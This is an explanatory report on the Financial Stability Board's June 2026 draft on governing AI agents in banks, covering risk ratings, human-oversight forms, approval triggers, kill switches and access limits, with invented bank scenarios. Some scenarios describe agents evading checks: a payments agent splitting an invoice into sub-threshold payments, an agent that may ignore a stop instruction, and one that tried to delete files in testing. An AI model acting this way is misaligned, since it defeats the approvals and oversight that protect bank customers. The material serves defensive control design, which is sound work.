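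The draft describes a large international bank that expected a new machine learning model to outperform the older, non-AI model in its trading business. In tests, the new model did not do so consistently, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. That decision was relatively easy because the bank had a working alternative and could compare the two models' results directly. A bank may have no older system to compare with an agent that takes on a new combination of tasks.

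## Who decides what an agent may do and who answers for it

A bank that cannot fully test an agent still has to decide whether to use it, for what, and who will be responsible if it goes wrong. The FSB's June draft spreads these decisions across the bank, from the directors who set its risk appetite to the department that wants the agent.

### What the board decides

The board and senior managers set limits on AI use before anyone proposes a particular agent. The FSB suggests that they could prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. When setting the limits, they consider how independently the AI acts, which customers it could affect, what the law requires, and how much the institution would depend on outside companies.

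A board can prevent many later arguments by stating clearly what AI may not do. If a hypothetical bank's board bars AI from changing a customer's credit terms by itself, a manager who wants an agent for credit limits knows from the start that it can only make recommendations. A statement that the bank has "a low appetite for AI risk" would be much less useful, because most managers think their own project is low risk.

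AI Standards Lab objected to using risk appetite as the standard. It argued that practice 1 lets an institution create as much risk, for itself and for society, as its top management finds acceptable, and that some institutions' appetites have been far too high in the past. It wanted the practice to mention regulatory constraints as well. The FSB states elsewhere in the draft that institutions must still obey local law, which answers part of the objection. But where the law barely covers agents, the bank's own risk appetite may be the only limit. In DIGIT's summary of the final report, practice 1 still refers only to strategy, risk appetite and objectives.

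Banks' representatives worried instead that directors would get too involved. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2026), a trade association for financial firms, complained in its *Response to Consultation* that the draft seemed to use "board" and "senior management" interchangeably, which could draw directors into the details of individual AI projects. GFMA also wanted boards to concentrate on strategy, risk appetite and accountability instead of approving individual models.

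A board cannot vet hundreds of agents, but it does need to know whether its limits are working. The FSB lists information a board might receive, including reports on high-risk uses, failures, the steps managers took in response, and audit findings. Without such reports, a board that prohibits automated credit decisions cannot tell whether anyone complied.

### Why a small job can carry a high risk

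When a department proposes an agent, the bank assesses its materiality and risk. Materiality depends on which operation the agent supports and how heavily that operation relies on it. Risk depends on features that could cause harm, such as the agent's autonomy, its access to systems and sensitive data, the range of actions it can take, and how feasible it is for people to supervise it.

Materiality and risk often rise together, but an agent with a small job can still be risky if it has wide access. The FSB warns that an agent with a task of low materiality could do significant harm if it can reach important computer systems or a large amount of sensitive data and then acts outside its limits. An agent may be given wide access for convenience, since granting one broad permission takes less work than listing the folders it needs.

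The FSB also asks for assessments of both inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards, and residual risk, which is what remains once they are in place. A bank needs both. An agent that can only search product manuals might have low residual risk, and so might an agent that could empty accounts if a payment limit didn't prevent it. Staff would need to see the payment agent's high inherent risk to know that a great deal depends on the limit and that somebody should keep checking it.

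GFMA and the IIF both pointed out that the draft's glossary does not define materiality, although the main text does. The factors used to assess materiality matter more than this omission. GFMA wanted them to include the agent's degree of autonomy, which the FSB counts under risk. The IIF listed criteria that its members may already use to assess materiality and risk together, including memory, data sensitivity, access to systems, and whether actions are reversible.

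The FSB accepts that a bank may assess materiality and risk in a single process, but combining them into a single score would be a mistake. If a bank rated both from 1 to 5 and took the average, an agent with a trivial job and dangerous access would score 1 for materiality and 5 for risk, for an average of 3. An agent rated 3 on both would have the same average, and the bank would supervise the two in the same way.

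### Three agents at one bank

Suppose the invented bank receives proposals for three agents. The first would sort incoming documents into customers' files, the second would settle card disputes by issuing refunds, and the third would change credit limits. The ratings below are illustrative, and another bank could reasonably choose different ones.

| Agent | Materiality | Risk before safeguards | Main safeguards | Risk after safeguards | Oversight |
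|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document sorting | Low | High | Access to new mail only; no power to delete or send | Low | Staff check a sample every week |
| Customer refunds | Medium | High | $200 limit per refund; daily limit on the total; no power to block merchants | Medium | The agent issues small refunds alone; a person approves larger ones and all refusals |
| Credit-limit changes | High | High | Recommendations only; a ceiling on each change; tests for unfair treatment | Medium | A credit officer decides every change |

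The FSB uses automated document sorting as an example of a narrow administrative task. If the sorting agent failed, clerks could do the work by hand for a few days and customers would barely notice. But the department's original proposal gave the agent access to the whole archive, including passport scans and payslips for every customer, which it could have deleted or exposed in bulk. Taking away that access removes most of the risk, so light supervision is then enough.

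The refund agent is material because it would settle every dispute the bank receives. With 1,000 disputes a day and a limit of $200 each, it could pay out at most $200,000 a day in error. A daily limit of $50,000 would cut that maximum by three quarters. Neither limit protects an honest customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses, so a person approves refusals and the residual risk stays at medium.

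Lending is the bank's main business, so the credit-limit agent is highly material. If it wrongly raised the limits of 100,000 customers by $1,000 each, the bank would have offered $100 million more credit than it intended. Limiting the agent to recommendations lowers the risk but does little to lower the materiality, because the bank would still rely on it for lending. The board's prohibition also means a credit officer must make the decision, however well the agent performs in tests.

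### When the job grows

Banks often try AI in less important operations first and extend it to others as they gain confidence. The FSB therefore asks them to repeat both assessments at regular intervals and after certain events, such as a decision to use the agent in critical operations, an incident, or a fall in performance. The new rating can also be lower than the previous one, since some risks shrink as staff understand the technology better.

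An increase in an agent's materiality is harder to catch when nobody formally decides on it. Suppose the credit department starts using payslips from the sorted files to assess loan applications. The sorting agent has the same code, tools and permissions as before, but a misfiled payslip can now lead the bank to refuse a loan. The agent's materiality has risen sharply without a project, a budget request or any other event that would prompt a review. The bank would notice only if it kept a record of who uses the agent's output.

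### Inventories and certified agents

Such a record belongs in the bank's AI inventory. In the draft, the FSB describes large international banks that keep one central inventory in dedicated software. The entry for each use of AI may include its purpose, its risk rating, the people responsible, the approvals they obtained, and its dependencies on other systems. Some banks that use less AI keep their inventory in a spreadsheet.

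Banks that deploy agents also record each agent's identifier, components and guardrails, and the tools it can access. Some reuse one agent in several processes and record its permitted uses and known risks under the agent itself. That way, if staff find a flaw in one of twelve processes that use a document-reading agent, they don't have to remember the other eleven, as they would with a list organised only by process.

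More mature organisations also certify agents. Reviewers examine an agent, approve it for use within defined boundaries, and record its status and permitted scope in the inventory. If an agent is certified to read invoices, a department could then use it for that purpose without a full review, but would need a new approval before giving it medical letters from insurance customers.

Certification saves repeated work, but it only covers the agent as the reviewers saw it. A safe agent may become dangerous when it is given another tool, and a new model could behave differently with the same tools. The case study does not include rules for when a certificate lapses. A new model or tool should suspend the certificate until somebody has repeated the relevant tests. The FSB expects the contents of these inventories to change because governance of agents is still developing quickly.

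GFMA asked the FSB to present inventories as an example and to let firms choose their scope and level of detail. That is reasonable for a small lender with two agents, which can manage with a spreadsheet. The argument is weaker for a large bank, partly because, as GFMA itself pointed out, business staff increasingly build their own AI tools with software that requires little or no coding. The FSB also warns of "shadow AI", which employees use without permission. Staff who bypass the approval process are unlikely to list their tools in an inventory, so a bank would also need to check which programs are connecting to its systems.

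### The three lines of defence

The three lines of defence each supervise an agent differently. In the FSB's example, the business unit assesses the agent's materiality, risks and controls. The independent risk function keeps an overview of AI risk across the institution and may itself assess matters such as data quality and legal compliance. The internal auditors provide assurance in proportion to the agent's materiality and risk.

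With the refund agent, the risk function could insist on a lower refund limit than the card department proposed, and the auditors would check that the software enforces the $200 limit in the written policy. Senior managers have to make this arrangement work. They answer to the board, which is responsible for the risk appetite and holding them to it.

In its draft, the FSB called it "essential" to keep audit, evaluation, risk management and testing separate from the teams that develop AI. The IIF disagreed that this separation was essential for every use. It described firms that work faster by grouping business, technology and risk staff together, but it wanted independent validation to continue. GFMA similarly argued that business units could test and monitor lower-risk uses without the second line of defence.

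They have a point, since a risk function that tests every minor agent itself will have little time for the dangerous ones. But their approach relies on the low rating being correct, and the department that wants the agent usually proposes the rating. The department behind the sorting agent could easily have rated it low risk because its task seemed minor. The risk function should at least check the ratings, even if it leaves the testing to others.

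One of the draft's case studies shows how responsibility for launching AI can overlap with responsibility for controlling it. A very large international bank found that scattered development had limits and created a central AI group under the chief executive. The group chooses which uses to prioritise, coordinates their launch, and makes sure business lines apply risk and compliance standards consistently. Central control should reduce gaps and duplication. However, a group whose success depends on launching AI has a reason to apply the standards leniently, so an independent second line matters more in a bank organised this way.

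### Accountability when machines do the monitoring

Banks increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. The IIF found that 81% of the financial institutions it surveyed were using AI to automate or support the governance of AI models in the first half of 2026. The figure covers uses from drafting documentation to monitoring a live system.

The FSB's draft states that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. A monitoring program can raise an alarm, but it cannot compensate a customer or be held accountable by a supervisor. People also choose the program and decide what triggers its alarm. If a bank sets the alarm for refunds above $200 and the agent wrongly issues a thousand $199 refunds, whoever set the threshold and the managers who accepted it are at fault.

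The IIF wanted the FSB to rename practice 10 "human accountability and effective oversight", arguing that software could do some of the checking as well as people or better. The proposed title fits the draft's position on accountability quite well, but it would have made it easier for a bank to claim it followed the practice when no person had looked at the agent's work. The FSB kept the name "human oversight", according to DIGIT's list.

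Another respondent, MSP Advisory, objected that the draft makes institutions accountable for AI built elsewhere without specifying which named person holds that accountability. The FSB does suggest that institutions record which staff are responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, for instance in a responsibility matrix. But a matrix may still list several people for one agent, each of whom thinks another is in charge. Naming one executive for each agent would be clearer, and some countries already hold individual senior managers responsible by law.

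Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for financial regulation in the public interest, argued in its response that the very nature of AI conflicts with accountability, responsibility and transparency, the principles on which financial decisions and regulation rest. The objection is strongest for decisions such as refusing credit, where a customer may deserve a reason that nobody at the bank can reliably give. Even then, accountability is worth having, though incomplete without an explanation, because a named executive can reverse the decision, compensate the customer and withdraw the agent.

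### When another company built the model

A bank remains accountable for what a model does even when it buys the model from a third-party provider. The customer has a contract with the bank, and the bank decided to connect the model to her account. If accountability passed to the provider, a bank could escape its duties by outsourcing them.

Before signing a contract, the bank investigates the provider. It can ask for a model card, which describes a model's data, intended uses, known errors and limitations. It can also ask for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Certification requires an outside audit and is evidence that the provider is well organised, but it does not show that the model can settle card disputes. The FSB cautions that these tools are generally not designed for finance, and that a model card may not explain how to connect the model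 safely to a bank's systems.

The contract can give the bank rights to information and audits, restrict what the provider does with its data, and set terms for ending the service. It can also require notice of changes to the model, so that staff know when their test results no longer apply. Thirty days' notice would give them time to repeat the tests, but only if the contract also lets them try the new version early and keep the old one running in the meantime.

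According to the draft, some international banks also check providers' release notes for new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. This is useful for ordinary business software, since a provider may add an agent to a product the bank bought years earlier for something else.

A contract cannot give a bank information that even the vendor lacks. In one of the draft's examples, a vendor admits that it does not fully understand how its language model arrives at a particular output. Warranties and indemnities can help a bank recover money after a failure, but they would not stop an agent from refusing valid claims.

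GFMA warned that institutions may lack the bargaining power to get the terms they want from AI providers, so protection through contracts may be unrealistic. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026), which represent banks operating in the United States, asked regulators to take account of banks' limited ability to control and monitor AI vendors, especially since those vendors have their own suppliers.

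In the IIF's 2025 survey, 58% of firms required the same level of validation for outside models as for their own, though in practice they often checked outside models less thoroughly. In the 2026 survey, more than half of institutions still could not validate both equally. Most said they could learn only a limited amount about a model's design, training data, and updates or retraining, and that they could not test its performance independently. The lack of independent testing is probably the most serious problem, because a bank can manage without seeing the training data if it can test the results properly.

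These associations represent firms that would benefit from lower expectations, and the survey answers come from the same firms. But the FSB also accepts that banks often have limited visibility into outside models. It advises banks in this position to use compensating controls, such as more testing before launch, stricter approval for certain actions, or restricting the model to uses of low materiality and risk. If these are not enough, the bank may decide not to use the model. Threatening to refuse the model is also a bank's best argument in a negotiation, although it is weaker when only a few companies offer comparable models.

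GFMA and the IIF both favour "shared responsibility", which sets out the duties of model developers, other suppliers and the banks that use their products. This division of work makes sense because only the developer can repair the model and only the bank can decide whether an agent may issue refunds. But it would be unfair to answer a customer's complaint this way, because the customer has no contract with the developer and cannot know which company made the mistake.

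Leaving a provider can be difficult even when the contract allows it. The FSB suggests that exit plans might include switching to another provider or continuing the service manually. The IIF replied that manual work could be unrealistic for agents that handle large volumes, because banks do not keep the staff in reserve. If one employee can settle 20 disputes a day, the bank would need 50 trained people to replace an agent that settles 1,000. For the refund agent, a second provider or a simpler program that handles only the most urgent claims would be more realistic.

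### Agents as "synthetic employees"

Banks have long decided what people may do and who is responsible for them, and the FSB tried to use that experience in its June draft. At the end of a list of steps for overseeing generative AI and agents, it suggested that institutions adapt their human resources controls as they use more agents, in a way that "treats them as synthetic employees".

The FSB did not specify what this would involve. For the refund agent, it could plausibly mean a written job description, checks before it started work, its own login, a spending limit, a manager, regular performance reviews, and a procedure for removing its access if the bank stopped using it.

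There was a good case for treating agents like employees. Banks already know how to limit a junior employee's spending and require a second signature for larger sums. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers reported that some institutions already give agents their own identities and manage them like human system users, with permissions based on their role. When an agent has its own login, investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. An employee also has a line manager, so the comparison might have encouraged banks to name one person who answers for each agent.

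GFMA objected specifically to the phrase, though it accepted that some controls on agents may resemble those on employees. A bank can, for example, give an agent a login and a spending limit without calling it an employee. GFMA thought firms should concentrate on accountability, being able to trace what an agent did, and oversight that matches the risk.

There are stronger reasons than GFMA's to drop the comparison between agents and staff. Controls on staff work partly because employees who steal risk losing their salary, their reputation and possibly their freedom, and an agent has none of these to lose. Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take two weeks' leave in a row, because fraud often comes to light when the person hiding it is away. Replacing an agent for two weeks would reveal little if the replacement were another copy with the same fault.

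Managers also judge people in ways that do not work for agents. A new employee who can explain the bank's refund policy clearly will probably apply it sensibly, but an agent could explain it perfectly and then refund the same claim forty times. If a provider changes the model, the agent may behave quite differently under the same name and login, so staff might not notice the change as they would notice a new colleague.

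The comparison could also blur responsibility. A manager whose employee breaks the rules can fairly put some of the blame on the employee. Managers who think of agents as employees might try to blame them too, although software cannot bear any blame. The FSB had already recognised one limit of the comparison in the draft's advice on cyber security. It recommended changes to access management because systems designed for human users do not fully suit agents.

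The FSB removed the advice from its final report and warned instead that "AI agents do not reason like humans", as Reuters reported. GFMA had wanted the advice deleted, though its letter may not have been why the FSB removed it.

Banks lose few practical controls from the change. The draft separately suggested individual identifiers for agents, minimum permissions, and a second authorisation for large transactions, none of which depends on thinking of an agent as a colleague. The new warning is more useful to the people who write an agent's instructions. An experienced employee clearing a backlog of disputes would know not to refuse valid claims to get through it, but a manager has to write that down for an agent and then check what it did.

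## When an agent must stop and ask a person

Written instructions cannot cover everything an agent will come across, so a bank also has to decide when a person will check the agent's work. In the June draft, the FSB calls human oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Oversight is not meaningful if an employee notices a wrong payment but cannot stop it, or if their bonus depends on clearing the queue quickly.

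### Six forms of human oversight

The FSB's draft lists six common forms of oversight. They differ in how much they slow the AI down and how much staff time they take.

| Form | What people do | Effect on speed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | Every case waits for a reviewer | High, and grows with the number of decisions |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in from time to time or when needed | Only some cases wait | Moderate, but somebody must be available |
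| Human-in-command | Decide how independent the AI is and set its limits | Individual cases do not wait | Low for each decision, but takes up senior staff |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps them monitor | Only flagged cases wait | Depends on the number of alerts |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the AI | None until someone uses it | Low until people have to take over the work |
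| Contestability | Reconsider a decision when someone appeals | The decision is fast but the correction is slow | Depends on the number of appeals |

The FSB suggests human-in-the-loop oversight where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving health insurance claims. The invented bank's refund agent handles 1,000 disputes a day. If a reviewer spent three minutes on each, the bank would need 50 hours of review a day, or about seven full-time employees. That is far fewer than the 50 it would need to settle the disputes by hand, but a customer who complained at midnight would wait until morning for a refund the agent could issue in seconds.

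The FSB's example of human-on-the-loop oversight is a chatbot that handles routine questions and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated or there are more requests than it can manage. The draft's definition is loose enough to include people who intervene only periodically. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has a stricter definition in *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework it gave its examiners in November 2026 for assessing banks' AI. The title is the agency's new name for AI in general. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), human-on-the-loop generally means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

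An employee who reads a weekly report on the refund agent could meet the FSB's definition but not the OCC's. The OCC's definition is better for payments, because a person with two seconds to stop a transfer has no practical ability to do so, even while watching closely.

Human-in-command oversight is meant for highly autonomous AI such as agents. It takes less of people's time because they decide on a few limits instead of thousands of cases, but it will not catch a mistake that falls within those limits. AI-in-the-loop helps people watch more cases than they could alone, but they then depend on the monitoring software to raise the right alarms.

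A bank can use several forms of human oversight for the same agent. At a hypothetical bank, managers set a $200 limit on automatic refunds, reviewers approve larger refunds and all refusals, and other staff monitor the small refunds that go out automatically. An approval trigger is a rule that makes an action wait for a person's approval instead of going ahead under monitoring.

### What can trigger an approval

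An agent's risk rating determines how strict its triggers should be, but staff still have to choose what sets them off. The FSB's draft lists high-risk actions, large transactions and steps outside the agent's original scope as reasons to require approval. It also mentions low confidence and user requests as reasons for a person to step in.

The payment amount is the easiest trigger to program, since every payment request contains one. But many harmful actions don't involve a payment. A payment threshold would not have stopped the life insurer's agent that tried to delete data files during testing, so the bank also needs triggers based on the kind of action.

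An agent's sophistication is a poor guide to which of its actions need a person's approval. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework allows banks to base human involvement on an action's potential consequences, reversibility and volume, and on the AI's autonomy.

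Reversibility is probably the most useful of these for writing a trigger. The refund agent can run an unnecessary search or write a bad draft without doing much harm, but it cannot recall a letter it has sent. It might sensibly have to ask before sending letters to outsiders, deleting records or changing a customer's address. The software can recognise these actions by the tool the agent requests, as long as each tool does one thing. With a general tool for updating customer records, the agent could correct a misspelt name or redirect someone's bank statements to a stranger, so the bank would have to split the tool up or check which fields the agent is changing.

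Departures from scope are harder to detect if the scope is written only as a paragraph of instructions. In the hotel dispute, the agent was assigned one customer's claim but asked to block every customer's payments to the hotel. Software cannot easily judge whether that request fits the spirit of the assignment, but it can attach the customer's account number to the task at the start and stop any request that affects another account. The agent could still read about the other complaints, but it would need approval to act on them.

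A trigger for low confidence works only if the agent's confidence scores match how often it is right. If an agent reported 90% confidence in 1,000 past disputes but was right in only 750 of them, staff should not let it act alone at 90%. Even a score that is accurate on average can fail in unfamiliar cases. For example, when a hotel changes the name on card statements, the agent may be very confident in mistaken refunds because all the information it has supports them. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to add an approval, but staff should not waive an approval that another trigger requires just because the agent is confident.

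Customers can notice problems that these conditions would miss, such as an agent that keeps answering the wrong question. In the draft, the FSB suggests that institutions consider letting customers opt out, ask for human help or request a review of an AI's output. But the FSB does not think institutions must always tell customers about AI, and a customer who thinks a person has already considered her claim has little reason to use these options.

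### A payments agent that splits an invoice

Suppose the bank also has an agent that pays suppliers, with these rules:

| Payment | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 to an existing payee | None |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | One person |
| Over $50,000 | Two people |
| Any amount to a new payee | At least one person |

These rules are easy to get around by splitting a large payment into small ones. If a supplier sends a bill for $54,000, two people should approve it. But if the agent pays the bill in 60 payments of $900, none of the triggers applies and the full amount is paid without approval.

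This could happen without an attacker. A manager might tell the agent to pay bills as promptly as possible, and splitting them would speed up payment, because small payments go through at once while large ones wait for a person's approval. Leaving the thresholds out of the agent's instructions would help only a little, since the agent could work them out from which payments are held up.

The bank can fix most of this with a cumulative limit, such as $10,000 a day in payments that nobody has approved. Eleven payments of $900 come to $9,900. The twelfth would bring the total to $10,800, so the software stops it and waits for a person.

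The limit should cover any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, the agent could send $9,900 at 11.59 pm and the same again two minutes later. If the limit applies to each copy of the agent separately, 20 copies could send $198,000 a day between them. The bank might also want a weekly limit, since one copy could send $69,300 in a week without passing its daily limit.

The daily limit should count only payments that no person approved. Otherwise, one approved $30,000 payment would use up the limit, and the agent would have to stop and ask about every $40 bill for the rest of the day.

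A separate limit for each payee would catch the split invoice much sooner. If the agent could send any one supplier at most $1,000 a day without approval, the second payment of $900 would need a reviewer. The overall limit would still help against small payments to many suppliers.

The rule about new payees also has a gap. If the software checks only the payee's name, it will miss a fraudster who poses as an existing supplier and asks the bank to use a different account number. The trigger should treat a new account number as a new payee.

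In each case, the trigger checks one feature of one payment, while the harm depends on the total across payments or on where the money ends up. Banks should therefore base triggers on the outcome they want to prevent, then test them by having staff try to move money without setting them off.

Banks also need to look at an agent's normal activity before setting its spending limits. If the agent usually makes 30 payments a day averaging $200, it spends about $6,000 a day, and a $10,000 daily limit would rarely interrupt it. A $6,000 limit would stop it on roughly half of days, and reviewers who see that many harmless payments may start approving them without looking.

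### Two approvers and restricted payment access

The June draft suggests stricter controls on financial transactions than on most other actions, as TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* noted. Besides approval by one person, the FSB suggests dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value and restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems.

Dual authorisation is most valuable when the approvers work independently. If each would miss one bad payment in ten, both would miss one in a hundred. But if the second person approves whatever the first has approved, the bank pays for two reviewers and still misses about one in ten. The bank could reduce this risk by hiding the first decision from the second person until they have made their own. The draft does not specify whether both authorisers have to be people. For the largest payments, both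 should be people, because two AI systems built on the same model could easily make the same mistake.

An approval also has to apply to one exact payment. If a reviewer approves a $4,000 payment to a printing company and the agent then changes the amount to $40,000, the software should cancel the approval and ask again. It should do the same if the account number changes. Old approvals should expire.

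The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For a supplier's bill, no answer should mean no payment, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. Waiting is riskier when the agent suspects fraud, because a thief could empty the account before anyone responds. The agent could instead place a one-hour hold on the account and ask a reviewer to extend or lift it.

Restricting direct access is stronger than an approval trigger because the agent can only prepare a payment, and a person has to submit it. With a trigger, the agent can send any payment the software doesn't stop, so a missing or badly written trigger could release money. But restricting access makes every payment wait for an employee, even a bill for $40, which would eliminate most of the time the agent saves. The restriction suits large transfers of customers' money but is excessive for small supplier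 payments.

### The fraud-rule agent

Analysts at one international bank approve each new fraud-detection rule that its AI agent proposes, which takes less work than approving each payment. The Asian Banker identifies this kind of approval as the most hands-on of the FSB's six forms of oversight.

The bank processes millions of payments a day. Spending ten seconds on each of just one million payments would take analysts almost 2,800 hours a day. A rule needs approval only once, and the software then applies it to every payment. Analysts can also test a proposed rule on last month's payments to see how many honest customers it would have stopped, although the FSB does not say whether this bank's analysts do so.

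Mistakenly approving a rule does more harm than mistakenly approving a single alert. A rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of one million daily payments would inconvenience 1,000 customers a day until someone noticed. Once a rule is live, no person approves each alert, so the bank still has to monitor how the rule performs.

The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, but the FSB counts updates as well as new rules, so a contribution could be anything from a new detection method to a small adjustment. The bank's fraud losses fell by over 20%, but the comparison had no control group, so it doesn't show how much these rules helped.

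The case study mentions approval only for new rules. If the agent can change existing rules without approval, that is a serious gap, because lowering the threshold for flagging a payment as suspicious from $500 to $50 could affect many more customers than most new rules would.

The fraud also continues while a rule awaits approval. If a scam costs customers $5,000 an hour, a ten-hour wait overnight costs them $50,000. The bank could use the agent's severity ratings to send the most severe patterns to an on-call analyst and leave the others until morning.

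### When to change the form of oversight

Oversight that suits an agent in March may be too weak by June. In the draft, the FSB suggests that institutions set triggers for changing the form of oversight, based on performance or users' requests. A user's request would normally move only that person's case to an employee, while poor performance could change how the bank supervises all of the agent's work.

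Suppose staff at the invented bank check a random 200 of the refund agent's small refunds each week. If more than 2% are wrong, a person must approve every refund until the problem is fixed. Chance will sometimes trigger this rule. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold in any week, which means two or three false alarms a year. That is probably acceptable for a bank that wants to catch a real decline quickly. A larger sample would reduce the false alarms but take more work.

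The harder problem is finding enough reviewers. If the bank suddenly had to approve 1,000 disputes a day, it would need seven trained employees that morning. The bank could instead slow the agent to a pace its existing staff can match, or let the agent continue with refunds under $50 and hold the rest. The FSB's description of kill switches allows for such partial measures, since it includes gradual transitions from autonomous to human operation as well as complete shutdowns.

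Software can tighten oversight automatically, because a false alarm only wastes time. A person should decide when to relax it again. Otherwise, after a week of unusually easy disputes, the software could restore the agent's independence before anyone had found out what went wrong.

### What a kill switch leaves unfinished

A kill switch has to work outside the agent, because the model may not follow an instruction to stop. Removing the agent's access to the bank's systems is more reliable, but staff may also have to cancel requests already in a queue.

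Even a kill switch that works perfectly can leave payments unfinished and records wrong. Suppose the payments agent has 40 invoices to pay, and an employee stops it just after it sends the 23rd payment but before it marks that invoice as paid. Seventeen invoices are still unpaid. The 23rd has been paid, but the bank's records show it as unpaid, so if someone restarts the agent from those records, it will pay that invoice twice.

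The bank can prevent duplicate payments by giving each invoice a unique reference number and programming the payment system to refuse a second payment with the same number. Staff should also compare the payment system's records with the list of invoices before restarting anything, because the agent's own account of its progress may be incomplete or wrong.

A paper on agents from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, covers completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes. In a foreword, Bryan Zhang of the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative, which worked on the paper, describes the goal as recovery that a firm can trust. This requires the firm to restore the service and to have confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records. The payments agent could be running again within a minute, but it could take the firm days to regain that confidence.

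Stopping a task partway can be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting it. The FSB mentions algorithmic trading as a use for complete shutdown. Stopping a trading program after it buys shares but before it buys protection against a fall in their price leaves the bank with a risk it never meant to take. A person then has to buy the protection or sell the shares.

Banks could have two ways to stop an agent. An immediate stop is best if an attacker has taken control, since every further step may do harm. If the agent is only making too many mistakes, it could finish the payment in progress, record it and then stop. Staff should decide in advance which to use, because they will have little time to think during an incident.

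An approval trigger can also interrupt a task halfway. If an agent closes a customer's old savings account and then waits for approval to open the new one, the customer has no savings account in the meantime. The agent would do better to request approval for the whole plan before the first step that is hard to reverse. The software should also recheck the facts after a long wait, because an account that held $3,000 when the agent made its request may be empty by the time a reviewer approves it.

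The FSB warns in the draft that recovery and rollback to a previous version can be difficult or impossible for some AI models. The OCC's framework suggests more preparation for agents whose failure would be serious. Morrison Foerster reports that banks may document and test how they would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the AI and recover. A useful test for the payments agent would be to stop it at a random point in a batch of dummy invoices and time how long staff take to work out who has been paid.

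### When a customer appeals

Contestability, the ability to appeal against an AI's decision, is the last chance to correct a mistake that didn't set off any trigger. The FSB's example is a customer who appeals against a loan refusal because she suspects unacceptable bias. The draft also mentions telling customers about any rights they have to an explanation or redress.

Appeals take little time because staff review only disputed decisions, but they miss everyone who does not complain. If an AI system wrongly refuses 200 loans and a tenth of the applicants appeal, the bank can correct at most 20 of the refusals that way. The other 180 applicants may never learn that the decision was wrong. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should correct that decision and look for similar cases.

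The employee who hears the appeal needs access to the original evidence and the power to change the decision. Rerunning the same agent on the same documents would be a poor appeal because it would probably repeat any mistake.

An appeal can also come too late. A customer who wins her loan on appeal after three weeks may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. For decisions like this, having a person approve the refusal before it takes effect is worth the higher cost.

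The FSB's examples are about customers, but an agent can also harm people who have no account at the bank. The hotel in the card dispute may bank elsewhere, have no login or complaints form, and not know why its guests' cards have stopped working. If an agent can request a block on a merchant, the bank should give merchants a phone number answered by someone who can lift the block.

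## Limiting an agent's access and recording what it does

Most of an agent's actions never reach a reviewer or lead to an appeal. A bank can still make them safer by limiting the systems and data the agent can reach, and by recording what it does so that software and staff can check it.

### Forty customers with the same name

Suppose the invented bank has a customer-service agent that answers messages and corrects customers' details. Anna Schmidt logs in and writes that she has moved house and lost her card. The agent searches for her name, finds 40 records, and mistakes them for duplicates of one person's record. It changes the address on all 40 and orders 40 new cards. A second agent, which handles the bank's post, then sends 40 account statements to the new address, so Anna receives the cards and statements of 39 strangers.

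The FSB's June draft includes four safeguards that would each have helped.

| Safeguard, used alone | Effect on the mistake |
|---|---|
| An identity for each agent | Prevents nothing, but staff can find the agent's changes and reverse them |
| Least privilege | The agent cannot order cards, so no cards go out |
| Permissions that change with context | The agent can change only the logged-in customer's record, so the other 39 customers are unaffected |
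| Limits on contact with other agents | The postal agent ignores the changes, so no statements go out |

If the agent has its own login, the bank can easily tell its changes from those of staff and can suspend it without locking out the customer-service team.

Identity is more complicated when an agent acts for somebody else. In its July 2026 response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase distinguished agents with independent identities from those that represent an individual or act as privileged parts of a system. An agent that arranges meetings for a branch manager may also be able to close accounts if it inherits all of the manager's permissions. A safer rule is to let the agent do only what both it and the manager have permission to do.

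Least privilege means giving an agent the minimum access its task needs. In the draft, the FSB also applies this to sub-agents, the helpers an agent launches to do part of its work. Banks need to consider permissions in combination as well. An agent that can read customer files and send email outside the bank can leak those files, though neither permission is dangerous by itself. The bank could let the agent email only the address on the customer's file.

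Plug-ins can undermine these controls. ZioSec, a company that tests the security of AI agents, warned the FSB that the tools and plug-ins agents use often come from public collections and run with the agent's permissions. A malicious plug-in could then do anything the agent can do.

Permissions that change with context would have helped Anna's 39 namesakes the most. The bank's software could give the agent access to her record when she logs in and remove it when the conversation ends. A thief with Anna's password would get the same access, but only to her account. The FSB notes that systems that set such permissions may use AI to judge the context, which adds another model that can be wrong. For an address change, the account-number check used in the hotel dispute would be enough.

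The FSB suggests limiting agents' contact with each other and with outside data and systems. The bank can lift these limits in stages. It might first let the postal agent read address changes without acting on them, and compare what the agent would have sent with what employees sent. JPMorgan Chase adds that agents should not automatically trust each other, so the bank's software would check every request between them even after testing.

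An agent with too little access fails at legitimate tasks, and staff may respond by granting it far more than it needs. Limiting access also doesn't prevent some mistakes. For example, the agent could still enter the wrong house number for Anna.

### What a useful record contains

To find such mistakes, the bank needs a record of each step. The FSB's draft suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision it makes by itself, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including what the agent took to be success. If the bank had limited the agent to Anna's record, part of the log might look like this:

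| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Anna Schmidt logs in; agent CS-07 starts (model version 4.2, instructions version 18) |
| 10:02:14 | Agent searches by name and receives 40 records |
| 10:02:19 | Agent writes that the records are duplicates |
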